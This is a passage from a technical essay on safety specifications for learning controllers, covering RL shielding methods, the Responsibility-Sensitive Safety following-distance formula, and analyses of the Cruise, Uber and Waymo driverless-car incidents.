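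CPO may be a weak baseline. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that it did poorly on their own set of tasks compared with simpler methods that adjust a penalty during training. Joshua Achiam was also the lead author of the CPO paper, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

REVEL stayed safe with little loss in performance. It did about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. The most informative comparison is with a version of REVEL that keeps its first shield throughout. Updating the shield gave better results on four tasks, and much better ones on noisy-road and mountain-car. In the cruise control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first, while REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

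Building shields took a lot of computing time, averaging 87% of REVEL's total on eight of the tasks. For noisy-road-2d it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network, even though REVEL built only five new shields in the whole run.

### What people wrote by hand

For every task, people supplied the set of unsafe states, a worst-case model of how the system moves, and an initial controller with a proof that it was safe. To model physics that involved sines and cosines, Anderson and colleagues drew straight lines above and below each curve and had the verifier allow for any value in between.

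The unsafe states took much less work to specify, because all of them are limits on a position, a speed or a distance, which people can write as a few inequalities. The experiments are good evidence that a learning controller can obey a rule that is already precise, but they don't test what happens when the rule is hard to state. Anderson and colleagues warn that inexpert users who get the specification wrong may feel safer than they are.

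One practical advantage of hand-written limits is that people can change them without retraining anything. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) built shields for networks that had already finished learning. One network balanced a pendulum, which the original rule allowed to lean by up to 90 degrees. They then tightened the limit to 30 degrees, with a matching limit on how fast the pendulum could swing. In 1,000 simulated runs, the old network broke the new rule 41 times. A new shield prevented all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of the network's 5 million decisions. If the rule had been learned from people's judgements, someone would probably have had to collect new judgements to change it.

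Shields intervene much more when the network is bad. On the hardest of the 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried, an oscillator with 18 variables, the shield intervened 93,703 times and added 21% to the running time. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

### Reading the state from pixels

So far the shield has received exact positions from the simulator. A real cart has to work out its distance from the wall with a camera or another sensor. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used an object detector to find the positions of objects in an image. The shield receives only those positions, while the learning controller receives the whole image. The researchers trained the detector on images made by pasting one picture of each safety-relevant object onto a background in many positions.

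The shield then has to allow for mistakes. For an object moving towards an obstacle, Hunt and colleagues allow an acceleration a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

where d is the measured distance, B is the braking, T is the time until the next decision and ε is a margin for errors in perception. For the cart, B is 2, v is 4 and T is 0.2. If it proposes to coast, a is 0 and the right-hand side is 19.2, so d − ε must be more than 4.8 m. That is the 0.8 m it coasts plus the 4 m it needs to stop. With an error margin of half a metre, the cart has to start braking when the wall appears to be 5.3 m away.

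They tested the method on four simple simulated tasks and compared it with PPO, an ordinary learning method. During training, PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task, and the shielded version took none. Rewards were about the same on three tasks, and on cruise control the shielded version earned 967 compared with PPO's 529.

One of the tasks shows why a separate constraint is useful. The controller earns reward for cleaning up messes, and hitting an obstacle creates more messes to clean up, so a controller that only pursues reward has an incentive to crash. The shield prevents it from crashing even when a crash would earn more reward.

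The proof assumes that the detector is never wrong by more than ε. Hunt and colleagues call this and their other assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", but that seems optimistic. Their images are simple, with objects that never change size. On a real street, a detector might miss a pedestrian completely, and then no margin is wide enough, because the shield has no detected position to apply it to.

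This specification is already partly learned, since a network determines what in the image is an obstacle. That places it close to level 4 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. The specification works because an obstacle has a position, whereas a rule about spilled sauce would need a detector for something much vaguer.

### A growing list of permitted states

REVEL changes the invariant but keeps the unsafe states fixed. One way to build Shah's whitelist would be to change the second property of an invariant from containing no unsafe state to containing only states that people have approved.

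Suppose the cart now carries an open jar of sauce. People watch it brake at 0.5 m/s² and approve. At that rate it needs 16 m to stop from 4 m/s, so it must go slowly or stay far from the wall. Next they approve braking at 1 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance to 8 m and lets the verifier prove a larger invariant. When they watch it brake at 2 m/s², sauce spills and they refuse, so the list of approved braking rates stops growing without anyone having to define a spill.

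The proof and the people would each cover cases the other can't. Someone who sees a still picture of the cart 3 m from the wall might well approve that state, but the third property of an invariant excludes it if the cart is moving at 4 m/s. People would still have to make the judgments about sauce, because the verifier can't.

One difficulty is that people can't approve every state one by one, so something has to generalise from the approved states to their neighbours, and it can be wrong. Another is that people might not understand what they are approving. The pendulum program of Zhu and colleagues has three conditions, each with 13 terms, and the first begins 17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω. Shah reprinted the program as a reminder that people can't necessarily interpret a learned program.

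Later research has made more progress on the model than on the unsafe states. In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) replaced the hand-written model with one learned from experience, though people still had to list the unsafe states. They tested the resulting system, SPICE, on the same ten tasks. SPICE starts with a random controller instead of a safe one, so its first attempts have no safety guarantee. It had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average, but the count was no longer zero, with 2 violations on one obstacle task and 1,861 on the other.

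The permitted set can also grow from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of states from which the system can probably stay safe. As the controller gathers experience, a program proposes a larger set, which is accepted only if it passes a separate check on fresh data. They tested this on a version of the mountain-car task, using two learning methods with 30 training runs each. Without a shield, only 9 runs of each method were completely safe, and with it all 30 were. With the shield, one method reached the goal more often, in 28 runs instead of 23. The other reached it less often, in 20 instead of 23, probably because the car has to build up speed near the edge of the permitted set.

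That task has only two variables, position and speed, and the method already divides them into a grid of 6,000 points. The number of points multiplies with every variable added, so the method in this form would be hopeless for a kitchen. Delgrange (2026) makes a similar criticism of the field in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, arguing that methods that verify during learning either need an accurate safety model or fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

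If a shield also limits the controller to states that existing data show to be safe, the controller never gathers data about other states, and the list of permitted states can't grow. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploration. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a shield that is safe with high confidence throughout learning and becomes less restrictive as its model improves. Test pilots face the same problem with a new aircraft, so they begin with cautious manoeuvres and extend the limits flight by flight. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) copies that procedure, starting from a region where a backup controller is known to work.

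All of these methods enlarge the set using evidence about how the system moves, such as evidence that the cart can stop in time. This evidence doesn't show whether people mind what happens to the sauce.

Some work uses people's judgements. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) permits only states close to those an expert visited, and treats a ring of states around them as unsafe. This whitelist comes from people, but a state can fall in the ring just because the expert never went there. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper, proposes letting a community add to a set of acceptable solutions after watching each candidate in use for a while. This is very close to Shah's idea, but the paper reports no experiment.

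*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that requires less human work. People watch simulated runs and stop each one when it first becomes unsafe. A program uses these moments to learn a region of suspect states, and a statistical method adjusts the region's size so that it covers at least a chosen share, say 90%, of the states that the person would call unsafe. In tests with quadcopters, the region served as a warning system and as a trigger for a backup controller that steers towards states known to be safe. Because the region marks forbidden states rather than permitted ones, the robot might carry on in an unfamiliar situation if nobody had flagged anything like it, whereas a robot with a whitelist would stop.

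## A formula for the safe distance between cars

REVEL's cart had to stop before a fixed wall. On a road, the obstacle is usually another car, which may be moving at 30 m/s and may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a hand-written specification for this situation. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

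They wanted a way to prove that driverless cars are safe without relying on test mileage. By their figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they thought the public would accept driverless cars only if the rate were about one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by test-driving would take some 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

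RSS begins with the duty of care, a principle in the law of negligence that people must take "reasonable care" when their actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret it as five rules:

1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

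The third rule means that a green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into one that is stuck in the junction.

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often level with each other, which is fine as long as the sideways gap is safe. When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires a "proper response". A car that has come too close to the one ahead has a short response time, during which it may still accelerate up to a limit. It must then brake at or above a set rate until the distance is safe again. A car that drifts in from the next lane must stop moving sideways. RSS does not restrict the driving the rest of the time, so a neural network could do it, with RSS as the shield.

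### Deriving the distance

The minimum following distance comes from imagining that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows.

1. The front car is travelling at speed v_f and brakes at b_f, so it stops after v_f²/2b_f metres.
2. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at a, so it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
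3. It then brakes at b_r and needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r metres to stop.
4. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' totals.

This gives

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. If the front car is a wall and the response is instant, only the cart's v²/2b is left.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The front car stops after 56 m. The rear car covers 15 m and reaches 31.5 m/s before it responds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 m to stop, and the minimum gap is about 83 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 83 m to stop, and the minimum gap falls to about 42 m.

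The other parameters matter too. The table changes one of them at a time and gives the minimum distance in metres.

| Assumption | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 83 | 42 |
| The rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 71 | 34 |
| The front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 102 | 61 |
| The response takes 1 s | 111 | 66 |
| The front car could stop dead | 139 | 98 |

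### What the theorem guarantees

The proof that a car obeying these rules never hits the one ahead resembles the invariant argument for the cart. The car starts at a safe distance, and no collision can happen before the situation becomes dangerous. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The proper response therefore ends with either a safe gap or the rear car at a standstill, and the same argument applies from there.

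The formula works only if the front car never brakes harder than b_f or rolls backwards. The rear car must brake at b_r once the response time is over, and it must have measured the gap and both speeds correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. Their central theorem, which they call "utopia", is that no collisions can occur if all road users always respond properly. A car obeying RSS can still crash if others do not. In the middle lane of a full motorway, for example, it may have nowhere to go if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and only not driving would rule that out. The guarantee for a single car is about blame, in that if two road users in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them failed to respond properly.

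When many cars are nearby, the computer works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on acceleration. This is possible because the basic rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to pull away from a car approaching fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

The original derivation assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, showed that the formula can fail when the rear car has the stronger brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The rear car can stop in a much shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car is faster for the first 1.4 seconds and gains about 2.4 m in that time, so if the gap were smaller than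 that, it would hit the front car while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases. Later, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to prove that the lengthwise part of RSS is safe and optimal.

### 83 metres or 42

The theorem holds for either 4 m/s² or 6 m/s², provided the car really can brake that hard, but the choice can change whether a given trajectory satisfies the rules. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, expresses the RSS rules in signal temporal logic. If we take just the rule "always keep the minimum distance", a car that follows at a steady 60 m has a robustness of −23 with 4 m/s², which violates the rule, and +18 with 6 m/s², which satisfies it.

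The longer distance is safe on more roads. Suppose a car keeps 42 m because it expects to brake at 6 m/s², but rain cuts that to 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 65 km/h after that car has stopped. The longer distance also reduces traffic flow. If cars are 5 m long and travel at 30 m/s, a lane can carry about 2,300 an hour with 42 m gaps, but only about 1,200 with 83 m gaps. Someone has to decide how much traffic flow to give up to reduce the risk, because that can't be determined mathematically.

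Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing the parameters as a trade-off between soundness (the assumptions rarely turn out false) and usefulness (the car doesn't block traffic), and argue that regulators should set them. The values could differ between robots and people, and between dry roads and ice.

Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 and published an open software library for RSS. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests a response time of 1 s for a driverless car, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, these values require a gap of 116 m. The braking figures come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but German drivers also learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 m at this speed. Intel acknowledges that its parameters may need adjusting for reasonable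 driving. It also acknowledges that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and using that figure for the front car would require an even longer gap.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) started from a customary distance, the German half-speed rule, and set the rear car's braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance would roughly match it.

### Ice, cut-ins and missed cars

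It is hard to choose a fixed value for b_r because braking depends on more than the car. Koopman and colleagues list worn tyres, overheated or wet brakes, slopes, bends, potholes and ice. The front car's braking is even harder to know, since its owner may have fitted better brakes. The two cars can also have different grip on the same road. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

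A single following distance that is safe for all cars and road conditions would be impractically long. With both cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate minimum gaps from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a car that can barely slow down, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a car with excellent grip. People would not accept a 727 m gap on a dry summer road.

The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, each with its own limits on braking and its own proof. The car must then work out which category it is in, using evidence such as the temperature, the map and whether it has just seen a ball roll into the street. This keeps probability out of the proofs, but the car is safe only if it has picked the right category. The paper was a joint project with Intel, which also funded it, so the criticism comes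 partly from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

Cut-ins are another problem. If a driver moves into the middle of a 42 m gap, the car behind is left with less than 20 m. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is at fault, but the fifth rule still obliges the car behind to avoid the crash if it can. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains that the car may have to break a traffic rule to do so, for instance by veering across a lane line. RSS assigns responsibility sensibly here, but the car behind may have no escape route. *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) concludes that RSS alone can't guarantee safety among human drivers, which is consistent with the theorem's requirement that everyone comply.

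The formula also depends on accurate measurements. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, object that RSS ignores the risk of perception errors and doesn't adapt its parameters to the situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately. They want at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect every object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough for validation. This argument relies heavily on independence. Two systems that each miss one object in 32,000 would both miss the same one about once in a billion, but only if their mistakes are unrelated, and heavy rain might well affect both.

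### Who counts as reasonable

RSS can't cover everything that other people might do, so it lets a car assume that they will behave reasonably, and someone has to define "reasonably" in numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is standing in a residential street. If the delay is half a second and the pedestrian accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², they could move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stay at least that far away. A footnote gives the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration as about 3.09 m/s², which makes 2 look fairly cautious, but the comparison doesn't show whether a child will stop after half a metre.

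The same question arises with road users the car cannot see. If a building hides a side road, another car could always be approaching fast enough to cause a crash, so a fully cautious car could never pull out. RSS therefore allows the car pulling out to assume a maximum speed for the hidden car.

Another case is a leader that swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The car behind may have no room to stop, because it relied on the leader to keep its own safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for the resulting crash. To prevent it, every car would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car hidden by the one ahead. At 30 m/s that takes about 45 m even with very strong brakes, and they say people commonly drive closer.

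*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay defending Guaranteed Safe AI, uses RSS as its main example of a safety proof that is useful in the physical world. It originally claimed that if other cars follow the rules, the protected cars will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. Later edits added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. These exceptions don't refute the theorem, but they show how easily even a supporter can leave out assumptions.

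### Fitting the numbers to human drivers

One way to choose the parameters is to look at how people drive. RSS then becomes a partly learned specification, in which people write the formula and only a few numbers come from data. Anyone can still read the rule and see what each number means.

In *AV Safety Metrics*, Elli (2021), a data scientist at Intel, fitted the formula to drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. A program searched for parameters that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept, while still separating ordinary driving from safety-critical events. Elli defined these events as braking at 4 m/s² or more, and they made up only 0.15% of cases. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) presents it as an advantage of the method that it can work with so few of them.

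The fit produced a response time of 1.92 s, which Elli then replaced with 0.5 s, an assumed figure for a driverless car. At 30 m/s, a car travels 58 m in 1.92 s and 15 m in 0.5 s, so this change by hand shortens the gap by at least 43 m, slightly more than switching from 4 to 6 m/s² did in the earlier example.

The data also can't show that the gaps people keep are safe. If most drivers follow too closely without crashing during the three hours of recordings, the fitted rule will allow gaps that are too short.

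In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the rule on 6,146 cases of one car following another, including 223 near-crashes, from a study of driving in Shanghai. They put RSS into two automatic controllers and compared the results with what the drivers did. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe.

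They still found the original formula too conservative because it assumes the rear car might accelerate as hard as possible while responding. Their version uses the car's most recent acceleration instead and adds a small gap for standing traffic. This version allowed higher speeds and shorter distances. In most of the near-crashes, the average minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) rose from 1.65 to 4.08 s with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 s with the other.

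Intel had considered a similar change, using the car's planned motion to shorten the gap, and decided against it. A car can speed up even when that isn't planned, for instance on a downhill slope, and if RSS becomes a regulation, the required distance shouldn't depend on the car's plan.

### What the standard settles

The engineering association IEEE addressed these assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846, which IEEE (2022) still lists as active. Intel's Jack Weast, who co-wrote the paper with Koopman, chaired the working group until 2022, when IEEE named Francesca Favaro of the driverless-car company Waymo as acting chair.

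For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model must make assumptions about. It does not make RSS compulsory or choose between 83 m and 42 m. IEEE's working group says the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321, added guidance in 2024 on choosing and checking the values, and an amendment to the main standard followed in 2025. These documents make it easier for a regulator to see what a company has assumed, but somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions are acceptable.

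RSS is still used, though more as one reference among several than as the agreed definition of safe driving. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were running it in their test fleet. Researchers are still adapting it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), for example, applies it to cars that hand some of their computing to outside machines.

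*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check when assigning responsibility for a simulated crash. Its main reference is a driver model linked to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard. One reason for preferring that model is that it brakes gradually harder as the danger grows, as a person does, whereas RSS switches between safe and unsafe at a fixed distance.

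## Driverless cars whose rules did not fit the situation

RSS is about avoiding crashes, but a driverless car also needs rules for what to do after a crash, for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and for school buses. Cars run by Cruise, Uber and Waymo on American streets have each caused or risked serious harm in one of these situations, and official documents describe what the cars did.

The fault in such a case may lie outside the specification. The software may have misread what was around the car (perception) or misjudged what would happen next (prediction), or the people supervising the car may have missed the problem (oversight). To separate these causes, we can imagine the same rule with perfect perception and prediction. If the harm would still have happened, the rule was at fault. We can also imagine a better rule with the same errors. Sometimes either change would have prevented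 the harm, and which failure to blame is then partly a matter of judgement.

### Cruise: pulling over after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived.

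Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash in a technical review that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph. The robotaxi is in the next lane at about 18 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m short of where it will hit her |
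| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop, then moves off again and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts, because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. To miss her completely, the robotaxi would have had to start braking as she landed, and people typically take at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. The Nissan hitting her was an earlier warning, but the software checked whether the Nissan or the woman would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether the two would collide. By Exponent's figures, a car that reacted the moment the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to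 spare, which seems hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion that even then the collision might have been unavoidable.

The dragging had a different cause. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software either pulled the car over or kept it in place, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software had the woman's position wrong and classified the impact as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over into the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software treated the pullover as unfinished. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them.

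Exponent traces the pullover to the robotaxi's false detection of a side collision, so the same rule would probably have kept the car still if it had located the pedestrian correctly. That makes the dragging mainly a perception failure. But the rule also allowed the robotaxi to move based on a classification that could be wrong. The Airbus software at Warsaw had a similar weakness because it relied on signals from the wheels. Exponent says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

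A cruder rule requiring the car to stay stopped after any collision until a person had looked under it would have prevented the dragging despite all these errors. But cars would then sit in traffic after every minor bump, where other drivers might run into them. Cruise designed the pullover to reduce that kind of risk and disruption.

The software carried out the response it had selected, so a proof that it always does so would have succeeded without preventing the robotaxi from dragging her. A proof that the robotaxi never moves with a person underneath would need a limit on how wrong the software can be about where people are, like the error margin ε that Hunt and colleagues built into their shield. Outsiders can't tell whether any sensible limit would have covered this case, because redactions in Exponent's analysis cover most of the pages on what the software did after the impact. Stanford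 CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes the heavy redactions and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

Hardly anybody who watched a car hit a person and stop on top of them would want it to drive on, but anyone collecting judgements was unlikely to have a recording of this to show people. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over 5 million. At that rate, the expected number of examples in Cruise's records was between 0.05 and 0.5. A system trained on judgements of ordinary minor collisions might even have learned the wrong lesson, since people would probably approve of a car that clears the road after a scraped door. To get an example, someone would have had to imagine a person under the car and simulate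 it, and a designer who had imagined that could also have written a rule for it.

Remote staff could not have done much either. Cruise's remote assistance team in Arizona monitors accidents, and one operator later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the hood. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation couldn't establish exactly what the team saw that evening. But the sequence after the impact took less than nine seconds, leaving little time for someone in another state to understand the scene and stop the car.

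Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It reported that with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was. The update changed the "collision detection subsystem", which both detects a collision and selects the response. Cruise didn't disclose which of these functions it had corrected, so it is unclear from the update whether the company saw the problem as one of perception or of specification.

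### Uber: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

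The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car was then about 100 m away, with ample room to stop. But the software didn't classify her as a pedestrian or predict that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk. It kept changing its label for her. According to *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, each new label reset the tracking, so the software lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. Moments later, it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan.

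By then 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these were known to behave erratically. They had also designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, in case the alarm was false. After that second, the software began a gentle slowdown and alerted the operator, who had about 0.2 seconds to respond.

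By a rough estimate, instant full braking might just have saved Herzberg if it had not been suppressed. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 21 m from her, and braking at 8 m/s² from 40 mph takes 20 m. If the brakes had taken half a second to act, the car would still have hit her, but at about 24 mph. Suppressing the braking therefore mattered, but less than what happened in the earlier seconds.

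The crosswalk assumption belongs to the world model M rather than the specification φ, because it was a false claim about how pedestrians behave. The suppression of hard braking does belong to φ, since it was a decision about what the car should do when a crash was imminent and how many false alarms were tolerable. Perception also failed, and the findings don't show what would have happened if the software had labelled Herzberg correctly from the start. A system built on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks might have recognised her and still predicted that she would stay out of its lane.

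An engineer could have proved that this car would never hit a pedestrian, using a model in which pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. The proof would have been valid, but it would not have protected Herzberg, who was not at a crosswalk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a more cautious kind of model, in which a person may step in any direction up to some maximum speed. That model would have covered her crossing, but it would still have needed reliable tracking of her position. A proof that the car followed its braking rule at the time would only have confirmed that it slowed gently and sounded an alert.

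Human judgements would have covered this situation much better than the Cruise one. People often cross away from crosswalks, and Streetsblog reports that pedestrians had used this stretch before, although the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet (110 m) away. A modest collection of judged clips would probably have included someone crossing as Herzberg did, and most people would have wanted the car to slow down. The judgements might have been less helpful about emergency braking. A person comparing two ordinary rides may well prefer the one where the car doesn't brake hard for no reason. Such preferences could have led to the same suppression of emergency braking that Uber's developers chose by hand.

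Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Gentle braking, at about 2.2 m/s², would have been enough to stop the car from that distance. Uber was describing how new software would handle an accident it already knew about, so this is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. It does suggest that the car didn't need better brakes or a cleverer emergency manoeuvre to avoid hitting her.

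The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The operator had been watching a video on a phone. Fortune reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because it wasn't compatible with the self-driving system. The specification relied on the operator as the last safeguard, but its alert came far too late to save Herzberg. An operator who was watching the road might well have saved her.

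### Waymo: stopped school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In Texas, a driver approaching a bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. With the weak "until" from the jar example, the second half of the rule is easy to write:

G (stopped for bus → (stopped W signals off))

Whenever the car has stopped for a bus, it must stay stopped unless and until the signals go off.

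On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

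Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had another rule against blocking "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. For a long time the two rules caused no known trouble together. Then a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

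The new prediction method triggered the failure, but the specification was more at fault here than in the other two cases. The rules to avoid blocking other vehicles and to stay still for a school bus are each reasonable. When they conflicted, the software wrongly put the first rule ahead of the second, so a mistaken prediction was enough to send a car past a bus carrying children. The remedy removed that priority, so a car should now wait even if it wrongly predicts that it is in the way.

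This is also the case where formal verification looks most useful. A proof that the car followed the rules as Waymo had ranked them would have succeeded. But if engineers had tried to prove the formula above, and had let the "blocking" signal come on at any moment, a model checker could have found a run in which the signal comes on and the car leaves too early. It could have found this before the August release, because the search wouldn't depend on how the prediction worked. It is unclear from Waymo's filing whether people wrote the ranking or the software partly learned it, and a learned ranking would be much harder to check.

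Waymo finished installing the update in all the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

In a later incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet established the probable cause, so it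 isn't clear whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the question or was careless.

No proof about the driving software could have prevented this, because the formula was correct but the car received a false value for "signals off". The incident is also a problem for learned specifications, because Waymo had asked a person for the kind of judgement that would go into a training set, about a scene as it was happening, and the answer was wrong. A specification can still be learned from a training set with a few wrong labels if most of the others are right, but a car that acts on one answer will repeat any error in it, unless it has a rule such as staying put when the person and the software disagree.

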